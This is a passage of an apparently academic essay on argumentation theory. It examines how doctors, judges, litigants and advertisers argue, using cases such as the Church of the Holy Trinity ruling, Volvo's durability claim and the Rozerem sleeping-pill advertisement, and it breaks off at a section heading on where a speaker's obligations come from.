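Some writers would prefer that doctors not argue for a treatment at all. Robert McNutt, whom Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans cite, thinks the ideal should be informed decision-making, in which the doctor provides knowledge and the patient applies her own values. There are good reasons for this view. When the evidence favors no single treatment, a doctor has no medical basis for preferring one. Patients often can't tell when a doctor's argument is incomplete. And according to Land and colleagues, patients are likely to hear even an openly phrased proposal as the doctor's endorsement, so a mild attempt at persuasion may have a strong effect.

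Zanini and colleagues reply that patients come to a doctor because they want help from someone who knows more. A doctor who states her view and gives her reasons lets the patient examine both, and they think this protects the patient's autonomy better than "artificial neutrality". The intensive care meetings partly support this view, since doctors there influenced families by leaving options out of a list, without openly arguing for anything.

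One of the doctors on the course objected that having to justify himself weakened his authority, and said he had not studied for 15 years for nothing. But his patients can't raise the missing questions themselves because they lack that training, so he has a heavier burden of proof.

A patient's agreement with the final decision does not show that the doctor argued reasonably. Engelsma measures how fully a decision is shared by how highly each party rates and ranks the chosen treatment, how similar their judgments are, and how much each has given up. Suppose a surgeon wants to remove a patient's appendix and the patient would rather try antibiotics. If the surgeon persuades him, the decision becomes more fully shared by these criteria, even if the surgeon exaggerated the danger. Engelsma distinguishes a shared decision from a shared process, and notes that a paternalistic conversation can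 end in full agreement.

Pilgram's 2025 article still lists as an open question how far a doctor may reasonably steer a patient, but the criteria for the individual maneuvers suggest at least a partial answer. A doctor may try to persuade if she has presented the options, says openly which one she recommends, and connects her reasons to what the patient has told her. She also has stronger grounds when the evidence clearly favors one treatment than when the choice depends mostly on the patient's preferences, so a surgeon can fairly press harder for removing a tumor than for replacing a knee.

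This is difficult to apply when the facts are frightening. Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans count it as a fallacy when a doctor dwells unduly on the dangers of refusing treatment, because this crowds out discussion of the treatment itself. Yet a patient with a bowel tumor needs to know that it may block the bowel, however frightening that is. The doctor should be just as clear about how likely a blockage is and about the risks of the operation.

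## Legal proceedings: when a third party must decide

A doctor who recommends an operation has to convince the patient, because the patient decides. In a lawsuit, the two sides have to convince the judge instead of each other. If Sally sues John over his dog's barking, she can win even if John denies to the end that the dog makes any noise.

Eveline Feteris worked out what this changes by comparing Dutch civil procedure with a critical discussion. She used the written codes, so her analysis covers what courts are supposed to do, which may differ from what they do. Dutch civil courts have no jury, and the judge decides both the facts and the law.

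### What the judge takes over

The parties to a critical discussion agree on starting points, divide the burden of proof and establish the result together. A court can't count on such cooperation, because the defendant usually takes part against his will and either side may prefer delay to a fair test. In Feteris's analysis, the judge therefore does what reasonable parties would have done jointly.

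Suppose that Sally claims compensation for her lost sleep. She and John then have fixed roles as plaintiff and defendant. Her claim and his objections, in the form that the procedure requires, define what the court will decide, so it won't consider an old quarrel about a hedge. The parties don't have to negotiate starting points, because the legal codes already contain them. Anyone who relies on the legal consequences of certain facts normally has to prove those facts. Sally has to prove the barking, but if John replied that he had already paid her, he would have to prove the payment. The judge can divide the burden of proof differently if a special rule or fairness requires it. How the burden is divided can decide the case, since a party who fails to prove her part may well lose.

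The judge also raises doubts that John may have missed, a role Feteris calls "supplementary antagonist". Even if John never appears, the judge has to check whether Sally has stated enough facts and whether those facts legally entitle her to what she wants. Sally might rely on the rule that failing to do something within one's power can be a breach of duty, and the judge would have to decide whether this covers failing to train a dog.

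The table sets the two procedures side by side. The last column applies the distinctions from *Reasonableness In Context* to Feteris's comparison.

| Critical discussion | Dutch civil procedure | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The parties take part willingly | The judge can set a deadline for a party's answer | Makes up for unwillingness |
| The parties agree on rules and starting points | The codes supply them in advance | Makes up for the parties' failure to agree |
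| Whoever advances a standpoint must defend it on request | Legal rules specify who must prove which facts | Specifies the general rule |
| The antagonist supplies the criticism | The judge adds legal objections | Makes up for an absent or unskilled opponent |
| The parties choose how to check disputed facts | The judge weighs documents, witnesses and experts | Specifies the general rule |
| The parties establish the result together | The judge decides and must give reasons | Makes up for the parties' failure to agree |
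| Anyone can reopen the discussion | The loser must appeal within a time limit | Serves another aim, legal certainty |

The categories overlap. Feteris explains several of these rules partly by legal certainty, meaning that people can predict how courts will treat them. For example, codes that supply starting points also let Sally estimate her chances before she sues.

Feteris argues that a judge's decision is no less reasonable than the outcome of a critical discussion, since it has to rest on a reasoned evaluation. The standard is stricter in one respect, because a judge has to apply the law and treat like cases alike, while the parties to a critical discussion choose their own starting points. Two neighbors who both believed in astrology, for example, could settle their dispute in such a discussion by consulting a horoscope.

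Still, a judgment can end a dispute without resolving the difference of opinion. John may pay and go on believing that his dog is quiet. The judge also has an awkward double role, raising objections to Sally's case and then deciding whether she has met them. Requiring the judge to give reasons helps, because the losing party can attack them on appeal and a higher court can check them.

Juries normally give no reasons, so this safeguard is weaker where they decide. Provenzano and Larson's *Civil Procedure as a Critical Discussion* nevertheless treats the United States' federal rules of civil procedure as a critical discussion in stages, designed to let judge and jury resolve the parties' differences rationally. A staged procedure can expose a claim to a good deal of criticism before the jury retires, but nobody can check in the same way how the jury used that criticism.

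### Two deadlines

The table contains two deadlines with opposite effects. The judge's deadline for answering Sally's claim gets John to state his criticism. If he loses, the deadline for an appeal prevents him from pursuing that criticism once it has passed. This gives Sally certainty, but it limits the general rules that John is free to challenge her standpoint and that she must defend it.

Suppose the court has ordered John to pay. A year after the deadline, he receives recordings showing that the barking came from the dog across the road. Some legal systems reopen closed cases in exceptional circumstances, but none apply here. Sally is right if she says, "The judgment is final, so you still owe me the money." But if she says, "The judgment is final, so it was your dog," she is evading the burden of proof, because the deadline has no bearing on which dog barked.

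This helps explain why relying on the deadline can be reasonable in law but unreasonable as a contribution to a critical discussion. The deadline is a good reason for Sally's standpoint about what John owes, but it doesn't support her standpoint about the dog. It also stops John from testing her standpoint about the dog where it matters most to him.

Legal certainty explains the limit better than protection against bad faith does, because a winner needs certainty whatever the loser's motives are. Without the limit, a rich loser might wear the winner down with appeal after appeal. But the limit also stops John, who is acting in good faith and has new evidence. If the rule were designed only against bad faith, the court would have to ask why an appeal was late.

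### When is 0.6 enough?

Courts also differ in how much proof they require. Goddu (2002), in *Context And Argument Evaluation*, distinguishes the support that premises give a conclusion from the support they need to give it. He points out that the same evidence may have to establish guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt" in a criminal trial but only by "a preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) in a civil one. *Argumentative Norms* gives a numerical version of the example, in which evidence that makes guilt 0.6 probable is enough in the civil case but not in the criminal one. Strictly, a civil court decides liability rather than guilt, but the disputed fact, such as whether the defendant struck the victim, can be the same.

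Goddu uses the example against I. T. Oakley, who held that when an argument seems to become weaker, it has usually turned into a different argument because new information has added a premise. In Goddu's story, Arthur one day adopts Descartes's aim of rejecting anything that can be doubted at all, so he rejects the argument "I see my hand attached, so my hand is attached." The next day he wants to get on with his life and accepts it. He has learned nothing new about his hand, and the premise supports the conclusion as well as it did before, but he now needs less support to accept the argument.

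The two verdicts may reflect different criteria for adequate proof rather than different norms. Civil and criminal courts can both follow the general rule that a party who has adequately proved a standpoint may maintain it. "A probability above 0.5 counts as proof in a civil court" would then be a criterion for applying that rule.

A simple calculation shows why it might move. Goddu suggests that the support we require depends partly on the harm of accepting falsehoods and of rejecting truths. Let *p* be the probability that the defendant did it, *W* the harm of wrongly deciding against him, and *M* the harm of wrongly deciding in his favor. If correct decisions do no harm, deciding against him has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *W*, and deciding for him has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Deciding against him therefore does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*).

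In the table, both errors are equally bad in the civil case, while in the criminal case a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

| With *p* = 0.6 | Civil case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongly deciding against the defendant (*W*) | 1 | 10 |
| Cost of wrongly deciding for him (*M*) | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of deciding against him | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
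| Expected cost of deciding for him | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Threshold | 1/2 = 0.5 | 10/11, or about 0.91 |

The factor of ten is only an illustration, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" is not officially a number. The factor also describes how bad the errors are, not how often they happen. A court with a threshold of 0.91 will not necessarily acquit ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts, because that ratio depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well the court can tell them apart from the innocent.

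Treating a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal is easy to justify, since criminal courts can impose the most serious sanctions in the legal system, as Lewis Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*. But this can't be the whole explanation for the criminal standard of proof. Ross also points out that the International Criminal Court uses the same standard for war crimes as a local court uses for petty theft, and it is very unlikely that the relative seriousness of the two errors is the same in both courts. A single standard is predictable, and it spares courts from arguing in every case about how serious each error would be. So legal certainty is probably part of the reason for the criminal standard, as it is for the limit on appeals.

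The gap between the two thresholds can change the outcome of a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes how Norman Fenton and Martin Neil modeled the case against Sally Clark, a mother accused of murdering her two baby sons, as a network of linked probabilities. They started with a probability of guilt of about 0.08. Bruising on both boys and the absence of any sign of disease raised it to 0.70, which would satisfy a civil court but should not satisfy a criminal one. Evidence that the first boy had been ill, which emerged only during the appeal, reduced it to less than 0.005. These figures depend on the probabilities Fenton and Neil chose, but they illustrate how much a court can miss by closing a case too early.

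### Relevant evidence that a court must ignore

A moving threshold is fairly easy to fit into a theory with general rules, but it is harder to explain why courts sometimes refuse to look at good evidence. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Relevant evidence that a court excludes could therefore have changed its estimate, at least slightly.

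The effect can be large. Suppose the other evidence against a man gives a 0.6 probability that he is guilty, which is odds of 3 to 2. The police then find a bloody knife in his home, a find 20 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. If the knife is independent of the other evidence, the odds rise to 30 to 1, a probability of about 0.97. With a conviction threshold of 0.91, the court should convict him if it may consider the knife and acquit him otherwise.

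The ban on using the knife limits the prosecutor's freedom to give a reason, so it conflicts with the rules of critical discussion. Under Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans's procedure, everything then depends on the purpose of the ban. Courts exclude evidence for several purposes:

- **Secondhand reports.** A court may exclude what a witness heard from someone who is absent, because the defense cannot question that person. This makes up for a missing opportunity to test the evidence.
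- **Earlier convictions.** A court may keep a defendant's record from the jury because jurors might give it too much weight. This makes up for a weakness in the people who judge the argument.
- **Unlawful searches.** A court may exclude the knife if the police broke into the man's home to find it. This discourages unlawful searches and protects privacy, but it does nothing to improve the test of whether he is guilty.

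The first two exclusions can count as reasonable adaptations of the general rules, but the last is in the same category as the limit on appeals. Acquitting the man is legally correct, but it would be a mistake to infer from the acquittal that he is innocent.

By objecting to the knife, the defense lawyer prevents her opponent from using a strong argument. But she has a duty to press her client's case, so calling her objection a fallacy seems unfair. We can instead treat it as a separate standpoint, that the law forbids this evidence. She can defend that standpoint with good reasons, and the judge can reject it. She has then argued reasonably for applying a rule that restricts the main discussion, and any complaint about the restriction should go to whoever made the rule.

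The right to silence conflicts less than it seems to with the duty to defend a standpoint, because the prosecutor is the one who has advanced a standpoint, and someone who only doubts it has nothing to prove. A court can treat "not guilty" as an expression of doubt, although in everyday conversation the same words would assert innocence. What counts as advancing a standpoint therefore also depends on the setting. If the defendant claims that he was at his sister's house, he has advanced a standpoint of his own and ordinarily ought to support it.

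Some legal systems forbid a jury to hold his silence against him, which is harder to justify. If guilty people stay silent more often than innocent people, the jury has to ignore relevant evidence. One reason for the ban is that a frightened or clumsy speaker may damage a good case, as Lothario did when he praised himself in front of the judge. Another is that the state has far more power than a suspect and might force him to talk. In both cases, the ban makes up for missing conditions of a fair discussion. But some people defend the right to silence because they think it is wrong to make anyone help to convict himself, however fair the questioning and however skilled the speaker, and for them the right serves a different aim.

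So the general rules still hold in these cases, but lawyers and judges can agree on a rule while disagreeing about its purpose. The procedure then gives no single answer until someone decides which purpose counts. Walton's approach would be simpler here, because any exclusion that serves the goals of a criminal trial could count as reasonable. But an analyst would then need another way to describe what the court gave up when it ignored the knife.

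### How judges defend their decisions

Judges also maneuver, because they have to give reasons for their decisions. They are supposed to apply the law and not their own preferences, so they have a motive to present their own choices as what the legislator intended.

Feteris examined a famous example from 1892. A church in New York had hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its rector. A federal statute prohibited helping foreigners to immigrate under a contract for "labor or service of any kind", and a lower court ruled that the church had broken it. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling. Justice David Brewer admitted that the contract fell within the letter of the statute but argued that Congress could not have intended to punish it.

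Brewer gave several reasons. The title of the statute mentioned only "labor", which people did not ordinarily associate with preaching. The petitions and testimony before Congress concerned cheap, unskilled workers, and nobody had complained of a surplus of ministers. General words can lead to absurd results if taken literally, as when a law in Bologna against drawing blood in the streets seemed to cover a surgeon treating a man who had collapsed. Finally, Brewer argued at length that Americans were a religious people, citing evidence as far back as the commission Columbus received from Ferdinand and Isabella.

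In Feteris's analysis, a judge who makes an exception to a rule must meet the burden of proof for it, and Brewer also tried to persuade his audience by starting from what American lawyers, and Americans in general, already accepted. He maneuvered constructively by beginning with the strongest objection to his view, the rule's wording. The petitions and testimony are also proper evidence of what Congress wanted, because they existed before the case and did not depend on Brewer's preferences.

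The rest of Brewer's argument is weaker. The statute exempted actors, artists, lecturers and singers, which Congress would hardly have needed to do if it had been thinking only of manual workers. Brewer granted that this reasoning had "great force". His argument about religion makes it unlikely that Congress meant to harm churches, but legislators can accidentally write a law broad enough to cover cases they didn't have in mind. An appeal to the legislator's intention is sound when there is independent evidence of that intention and the judge deals with the evidence against it. It derails when the judge decides what would be sensible and then treats it as indisputable that the legislator intended it.

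Arguers can misuse the wording of a law in a similar way. *Strategic Manoeuvring with Linguistic Arguments in the Justification of Legal Decisions* (Feteris, 2009) discusses a Dutch case in which a civil servant refused to marry two women. The Civil Code said that a man could marry only a woman and a woman only a man. The couple's side argued that this only prohibited polygamy, because it meant that one man could marry only one woman. The courts, including the Supreme Court in 1990, called this a disputable literal reading that misunderstood the purpose of the law. The Netherlands later introduced same-sex marriage through new legislation.

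According to Feteris, an argument can rely on a rule's wording alone only if nobody disputes how the rule applies to the case and the argument uses the accepted standard meaning. Otherwise, the wording can support an interpretation only alongside other reasons, such as the purpose of the rule. By these conditions, the couple's argument failed because it treated a contested reading as a shared starting point and evaded the burden of proof by offering no further reasons for that reading.

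Her first condition is too strict. People rarely go to court over a rule whose application nobody disputes, so wording alone would almost never be enough in the cases that get there. A party could also disqualify even the plainest wording by raising a far-fetched doubt. A better test would be whether a lawyer could seriously defend another reading.

Judges can also reinterpret one another's decisions. *Strategic Manoeuvring In The Case Of The 'Unworthy Spouse'* (2010) analyzes a Dutch case in which a man murdered his 72-year-old wife after five weeks of marriage and then claimed his share of their common property. The Civil Code entitled him to it, but the Court of Appeal rejected his claim, mainly because of two legal principles that amount to saying nobody should profit from deliberately causing another person's death. It added in passing that reasonableness and fairness would also justify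 an exception.

The husband appealed to the Supreme Court, which agreed that he should get nothing but did not want general principles to override a basic rule of family law. It therefore made reasonableness and fairness the main ground, limited the exception to the special circumstances of the case, and reduced the principles to supporting reasons. It presented this as what the Court of Appeal had meant, and rejected the husband's objection to using the principles as a direct ground because, on this reading, the Court of Appeal had never done so.

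*Strategic Manoeuvring In The Case Of The 'Unworthy Spouse'* (2010) describes this as maneuvering within the latitude the institution gives the court, since Dutch judges may supply the legal grounds for a decision themselves. That authority justifies introducing a new ground, but not attributing it to the Court of Appeal. The husband had attacked the argument the lower court actually gave, and the Supreme Court answered him by replacing it with another, a misreading that no higher Dutch court could correct. As the same analysis observes, the court could have dismissed his appeal without replacing the argument. It could have said openly that the lower court had reached the right result for the wrong reason. The parties would then have known the real grounds for the decision, which is why judges have to give reasons.

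## Advertising: when the audience knows the speaker is selling

An advertiser argues for one side only, as a lawyer does in court, but has no opponent to answer the case and no judge to decide it. The usual defense is that everyone knows an advertisement is meant to sell and can allow for that. This defense matters only if advertisers argue at all, which some theorists deny.

### Do advertisements argue?

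A Christmas advertisement for Energizer batteries shows a boy with a brush full of red paint, smiling down at a white dog. The slogan is "Never let their toys die." Kjeldsen (2010), in *Visual Tropes And Figures As Visual Argumentation*, reconstructs the advertisement's argument. Parents should buy these batteries because they keep toys working for a long time. Working toys keep children occupied, and children with nothing to do may paint the dog. Viewers have to supply most of these steps. Kjeldsen thinks they can because they already know the conclusion, since every commercial advertisement supports the claim "Buy this!"

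Theorists with different approaches agree that such reconstructions are possible. In *Enthymemes and Argumentation Schemes in Health Product Ads*, Walton fills in the unstated premises of health advertisements. In *Argumentation Theorists Argue that an Ad is an Argument*, Ripley (2008) finds that advertisements fit the leading definitions of argument, from Aristotle's to van Eemeren and Grootendorst's. In *Seeing reasons*, Slade rejects the common assumption that images persuade people irrationally, and finds arguments in advertisements that consist mainly of pictures.

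Ralph Johnson disagrees, and he chose a difficult case for his side. The oil company Shell had published a long text defending its conduct in Nigeria. The text had few pictures and advertised no product, and it gave reasons and mentioned objections. In *Interpreting Shell's 'Clear Thinking in Troubled Times'*, Johnson first treats the text as an argument and finds it a poor one. Shell remarked that "slogans, protests and boycotts don't offer answers" but did not discuss why people were boycotting it. It mentioned charges of environmental devastation without specifying what they were or who had made them.

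Johnson points out that Shell must have known these objections in detail and had the time and skill to answer them. He infers that the company never intended to argue and only wanted to appear to. In his view, advertisers generally imitate argument, so looking for fallacies in advertisements is like faulting a poem for its logic. He also warns that people who spot a fallacy in an advertisement may wrongly believe that it can no longer influence them.

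The warning is sensible, but the inference is doubtful. Politicians also know the objections to their policies and leave them unanswered when that helps them, yet everyone still treats them as arguing. Shell asked readers to accept a view of its conduct and offered reasons for it, which is enough to make it responsible for those reasons, whatever its executives privately intended. A poet who urges young people to marry has not made a comparable commitment.

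Still, some advertisers persuade without giving reasons. Blair, in *The Rhetoric of Visual Arguments*, accepts that pictures can express arguments but doesn't want to call all persuasion argument. A robber's gun is persuasive, for instance, but it isn't an argument. If a perfume company shows only a beautiful couple on a beach, an analyst could write "Buy this perfume and you will be loved" underneath, but the argument might be more hers than the company's. *Do Advertisers Argue In Their Campains?* (1998) concedes that reconstructing sales arguments takes some charity, since the analyst has to add premises and reword claims. It is safest to reconstruct an argument only where the words or pictures make a particular reason obvious, as the paintbrush does.

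### Advertising as an activity type

Pollaroli (2013), in *T(r)opical patterns in advertising*, follows van Eemeren in describing product advertising as a difference of opinion in which only one party has a standpoint. The company defends the view that people should buy the product, and potential buyers only have doubts. The table covers ordinary advertisements and prescription drug advertisements, using the same grid as for other practices.

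| Part of the grid | Product advertisement | Prescription drug advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial situation | Whether to buy the product; the consumer decides | Whether to take the drug; the patient needs a doctor's agreement |
| Starting points | Tastes and beliefs that the advertiser assumes; consumer law | The same, with a duty to mention risks |
| Argumentative means | Reasons in words and pictures; objections only if the advertiser raises them | Reasons for taking the drug, with information that counts against it |
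| Outcome | A purchase or none; no joint conclusion | A request to a doctor, or none |

Because nobody replies, the advertiser has to guess what people doubt. *Constructing The (Imagined) Antagonist In Advertising Argumentation*, a 2002 conference paper, argues that advertisers also construct their antagonist, partly by including some people in the audience and excluding others. The advertiser can then choose doubts that are easy to answer. For example, a battery company would rather address a parent who worries about bored children than one who wonders whether a cheaper battery would be good enough.

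Advertising is an unusual activity type because its institutional point is commercial. A member of the European Parliament who wants to please voters at home still has to contribute to a decision about a law, whereas an advertiser has no purpose beyond selling. Whether a move suits that purpose is therefore little guide to whether it is reasonable, and the limits on advertisers come mostly from outside, through consumer law.

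### What the audience can allow for

Advertisers rarely mention what is good about a rival's product. A doctor who left out the alternatives would be failing in her duty to inform the patient, but consumers do not expect a car company to recommend another company's cars. This departs less from a critical discussion than it seems to, because in a critical discussion the antagonist supplies the objections. Consumers have to find the objections to an advertisement, with help from rival advertisers, reviewers and friends, and knowing that the company is selling something gives them a reason to look for them.

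Exaggeration is a harder case. Snoeck Henkemans (2013), in *The use of hyperbole in the argumentation stage*, treats it as a way of presenting a reason that can make the reason look stronger. She quotes a coffee seller who claims that nothing tastes better than a cup made from freshly ground beans. She does not consider the claim fallacious just because it is literally untrue, since readers know to scale it down. The seller is committed only to something like "freshly ground coffee is very good."

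In Snoeck Henkemans's other commercial example, a company that sells courses in better thinking claims that its methods work and that "hundreds of thousands of people can confirm this." Readers may suspect the number is inflated, but they can't tell whether to scale it down to 50,000 or 50. If someone challenges the figure, the company can retreat to a smaller one. She warns that such vagueness can protect an argument from criticism, which makes it a derailment.

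Kreider (2022), in *Argumentative Hyperbole as Fallacy*, thinks she is too lenient. An exaggeration would lose some of its power to persuade if people corrected it, and if they don't, they are accepting a conclusion because of something false. Kreider therefore considers an exaggeration deceptive when it strengthens an argument.

Kreider's reasoning is sound for exaggerations that serve as evidence, such as an inflated number of satisfied customers, but it doesn't show that the coffee seller did anything wrong. A reader who scales down the claim about taste has learned only that the seller is enthusiastic about coffee, though the phrase may still have caught her attention. Evident exaggeration is excusable because it adds almost nothing to the seller's argument once readers recognize it.

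Pictures can be exaggerated too. Pollaroli discusses a Nike advertisement in which a training shoe takes the place of the sheet that firefighters hold out for people jumping from a building. In her reconstruction, the sheet and the shoe are both elastic surfaces, and the sheet protects people from impact, so the shoe does too. No adult would think the shoe could break a fall from a building, but a runner with bad knees could reasonably conclude that these shoes cushion a landing better than most, and Nike should be able to support that claim.

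The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive draws a similar line. Advertisers may make exaggerated statements or "statements which are not meant to be taken literally", but they may not give false information that is likely to influence a purchase, or present correct information in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer. If an advertiser could foresee that a claim would mainly affect a vulnerable group, such as children, the test is how an average member of that group would take it.

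The ban on misleading truths matters because advertisers can deceive people without lying. In the late 1960s, according to Johnson, Volvo told North Americans that nine out of ten of its cars sold there in the previous ten years were still on the road. This was true, and it suggested that a Volvo had a 90% chance of lasting ten years. But seven out of ten of those cars were less than five years old. If all seven were still running, Volvo's figure required only two of the three older cars to be running, so the survival rate for older cars could have been as low as 67%. When two logic students complained, a Volvo vice-president told them that a true claim could not be misleading.

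Knowing that Volvo wanted to sell cars would not have helped anyone find the mistake. A suspicious reader might have doubted the figure, but it was correct, and the reader had no way of knowing the ages of the cars. An advertiser can be excused for being one-sided when the audience knows it is selling, because people can look elsewhere for the other side. That does not excuse creating a false impression about facts that only the company has.

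The directive addresses this imbalance by letting a court or regulator place the burden of proof on the advertiser. They can require evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. In a critical discussion, by contrast, failing to prove a claim never establishes the opposite. The directive's rule is reasonable because it compensates for consumers' inability to question the advertiser themselves, which a fair discussion would allow.

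The excuse does not cover disguised advertising, because people can allow for the speaker's interest only if they know about it. The directive therefore bans companies from paying for what looks like journalism without making the payment clear, and from posing as consumers.

### Advertising a drug to patients

The United States lets companies advertise prescription drugs directly to the public, which the European Union prohibits. American law requires these advertisements to present a fair balance between a drug's benefits and its risks. The company therefore has to sell the drug while also doing some of what a doctor does in a consultation, although it knows nothing about the individual patient.

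Mohammed and Schulz (2010), in *Argumentative Insights For The Analysis Of Direct-To-Consumer Advertising*, think the two aims are compatible in principle. A company could answer patients' doubts and rivals' claims with good arguments, which would help patients decide and might also persuade them to ask for the drug. To see what companies actually do, they reconstructed Takeda Pharmaceuticals' advertisement for a sleeping pill called Rozerem:

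1. **Standpoint.** Rozerem is a good treatment for insomnia. Takeda expresses this more strongly by calling it a sleep aid like no other.
2. **Approval.** Rozerem is approved for adults who have trouble falling asleep.
3. **Safety.** It is the first and only prescription sleep aid with no potential for abuse or dependence. Takeda supports this by referring to clinical studies in which it showed none.
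4. **Freedom to stop.** People can take it when they need it and stop when they don't.
5. **Dreams.** Rozerem makes people dream. Takeda leaves readers to infer this from the opening line, which tells them that when they can't sleep, they can't dream.

Someone deciding whether to take a drug wants to know how well it works, what harm it may do and whether something else would be better. Takeda's strongest reason is its claim about safety. It addresses a real worry about sleeping pills, distinguishes Rozerem from other drugs and has some support, although finding no sign of dependence in certain studies does not show that the drug has no potential for it.

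The other two reasons don't support the claim that Rozerem is like no other, because the maker of any sleeping pill approved for the same purpose could cite that approval, and any pill that works would let people dream. None of the ad's reasons indicates how much sooner a person who takes Rozerem will fall asleep, which is probably what someone lying awake most wants to know.

Mohammed and Schulz classify the last two reasons as "convenience appeals", which concern advantages other than the drug's medical effects. They conclude that Takeda was addressing consumers rather than patients who want to take part in their own treatment. However, the freedom to stop is hard to classify, because being unable to stop taking a drug is a large part of the harm of dependence.

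It is also unclear whether Rozerem is typical. Mohammed and Schulz cite a study by Bell, Kravitz and Wilkes of 320 drug advertisements in 18 American magazines between 1989 and 1998. Companies described their drugs as effective in 57% of the advertisements, as convenient in 38% and as safe in only 11%. These figures suggest that companies more often left out safety than focused on convenience, though the study predates Rozerem and counts words rather than examining the role each reason plays.

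A company can also satisfy a duty to inform while making the information easy to miss. Abel and colleagues examined advertisements for cancer drugs in three magazines for patients. The companies gave roughly as much text to risks as to benefits, but they put the benefits in the top third of the advertisement and the risks typically in the bottom third. The largest type they used for benefits was also about twice the size of the largest type for risks, so a patient who read only the large print would have received a one-sided case.

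Advertisers choose their reasons partly to answer objections in advance. Snoeck Henkemans's *Argumentative patterns in over-the-counter medicine advertisements* (2016) describes a basic argument for such medicines that companies extend. Her *Argumentative patterns using symptomatic argumentation in OTC-medicine advertisements* (2017) examines how they support two further claims, that the product is safe and that there is no better alternative. Takeda makes both claims for Rozerem. A careful patient would ask about both, so an advertiser who supports them well helps the patient as well as the company.

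Advertisers can also address doubts by letting a user of the product speak. *Experience-based authority argumentation in direct-to-consumer medical advertisements* (Wierda, 2015) studies endorsers who claim to have felt a product's benefits and advise others to try it. Suppose Sally has a painful knee and sees an advertisement in which a woman says a supplement got her walking again. Sally could ask whether the woman really took the supplement, whether it caused her improvement, and whether the woman's knee problem was like Sally's.

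Wierda points out that the advertiser can anticipate these questions. The woman might mention that she has the same kind of arthritis as Sally and that a trial found similar results in most patients, which would give Sally something to check. If she only adds that she was skeptical at first, she seems to address Sally's doubts but gives her no reason to drop them. Even a sincere endorser can't know from her own recovery whether the supplement caused it, since knees sometimes improve by themselves.

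Prescription drugs have a further safeguard, because the patient has to persuade a doctor. Mintzes, Toop and Mangin (2010) describe a study in which patients and their doctors filled in matching questionnaires. Doctors prescribed three quarters of the advertised drugs that patients requested. They considered half of these new prescriptions only "possible" or "unlikely" choices for other, similar patients, compared with one in eight of the new prescriptions that patients had not requested. Patients who ask for a drug may differ from those who don't, so the study can't show that advertising caused the difference. It does show that doctors often granted requests they had doubts about, and so failed to provide the criticism that patients can't provide themselves.

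### Does everyone know it is an advertisement?

People seem to have little trouble recognizing that an ordinary advertisement contains an argument. Mohammed and Schulz mention a pilot study by Rubinelli and colleagues in which 71 of 72 people recognized the argumentative structure of the drug advertisements they saw. This is strong support for Kjeldsen's side of the debate, but it doesn't show whether those people trusted the arguments less because a company was making them.

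Audiences may not realize that an advertisement is selling something when it leaves out the product. In a help-seeking advertisement, a drug company describes a condition and urges people to see a doctor, without naming a drug. *Consumer perceptions of product‐claim versus help‐seeking direct‐to‐consumer advertising* (2010) reports three experiments with 413 participants, who considered such advertisements highly informative and without persuasive intent. The information may well be useful, but the company pays for the advertisement because some of the people who see a doctor will be prescribed its drug. The participants apparently did not take this into account.

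An advertisement that resembles a news article raises the same problem, because a reader who takes it for journalism has no reason to look for what the company left out.

The excuse that everyone knows an advertiser is selling is therefore strongest for television commercials and posters, and weakest for formats in which advertisers gain most from being mistaken for someone else. A label meets the legal requirement for openness, but it excuses one-sidedness only if readers notice it. If an advertiser puts the label where few people look and someone complains that the ad left out objections, the advertiser can't fairly reply that readers should have expected a sales pitch.

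## Where a speaker's obligations come from

A surgeon who recommends an operation has to mention the alternatives, but the maker of a sleeping pill does not have to mention other companies' pills. The rhetoric scholar Jean Goodwin thinks that speakers create many of their obligations themselves. In *Argument Has No Function* (2007), she rejects the natural alternative, which is to explain obligations by the purpose of the activity. On that explanation, the surgeon must do whatever is needed to find the right treatment for the patient because that is what a consultation is for, while an advertisement exists to sell.

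Walton and the pragma-dialecticians disagree about whether the rules of argument are general, but Goodwin finds the same three claims in the work of both, and in Ralph Johnson's:

1. People argue as part of a joint activity, which is something they recognize that they are doing together. A tango is a joint activity and a war is not.
2. This activity has the function of producing something good for society.
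3. The norms of argument include the rules that people must follow for the activity to fulfill that function.

For Walton, the joint activity is a type of dialogue, and every type produces some good. Even a quarrel can bring hidden grievances into the open and so save a relationship. For pragma-dialecticians, the activity is a critical discussion, which resolves a difference of opinion. For Johnson, it is the general practice of exchanging arguments, which makes people more rational. Each derives the activity's norms from the good it produces. Walton, for example, explains the burden of proof by the need to end discussions that might otherwise go on forever, since parties can stop once they know how strong a case has to be and whether it has been made.

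Goodwin agrees that arguing is useful, but she denies that theorists can discover what arguers owe each other by asking what the activity is for. She also doubts that the joint activities exist, but she concentrates on the claims about functions and norms.

### Does arguing do what it is supposed to do?

The sociologist Robert Merton defined the functions of an institution as its observed consequences that help a society adapt. Goodwin uses his definition to ask what evidence theorists have for the functions they assign to argument. Someone who thinks arguing resolves disagreements might show, for instance, that people reach more agreement in societies where they argue more. She found that theorists offered no such evidence and usually just stated the function at the outset.

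There is some evidence that arguing has other effects. Deborah Schiffrin studied Jewish speakers who argued for the sake of arguing and to maintain their relationships, without trying to settle anything. Gary Fine found that debating let bright high school students try out outrageous claims within the rules of a game. The effect most people notice is anger. Goodwin speculates that rich and educated people may favor settling disputes by argument because they tend to argue better and expect to win. When poorer people lose, she suggests, they may blame themselves instead of the injustice that left them unprepared.

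She illustrates this with the burden of proof in American college debates, where anyone who proposes a change to the status quo has to make a case for it. The rule gives a debate an orderly start, but it also favors people who are content with things as they are, and Thomas Goodnight has argued that it expresses a conservative political philosophy. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's principle that whoever disturbs shared assumptions should go first also favors them. A tenant who objects to a customary charge would have to go first, no matter how much the custom benefits her landlord. We can't tell from such a rule alone whether people keep it because it helps everyone or because it helps those who made it.

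### From a useful activity to a duty
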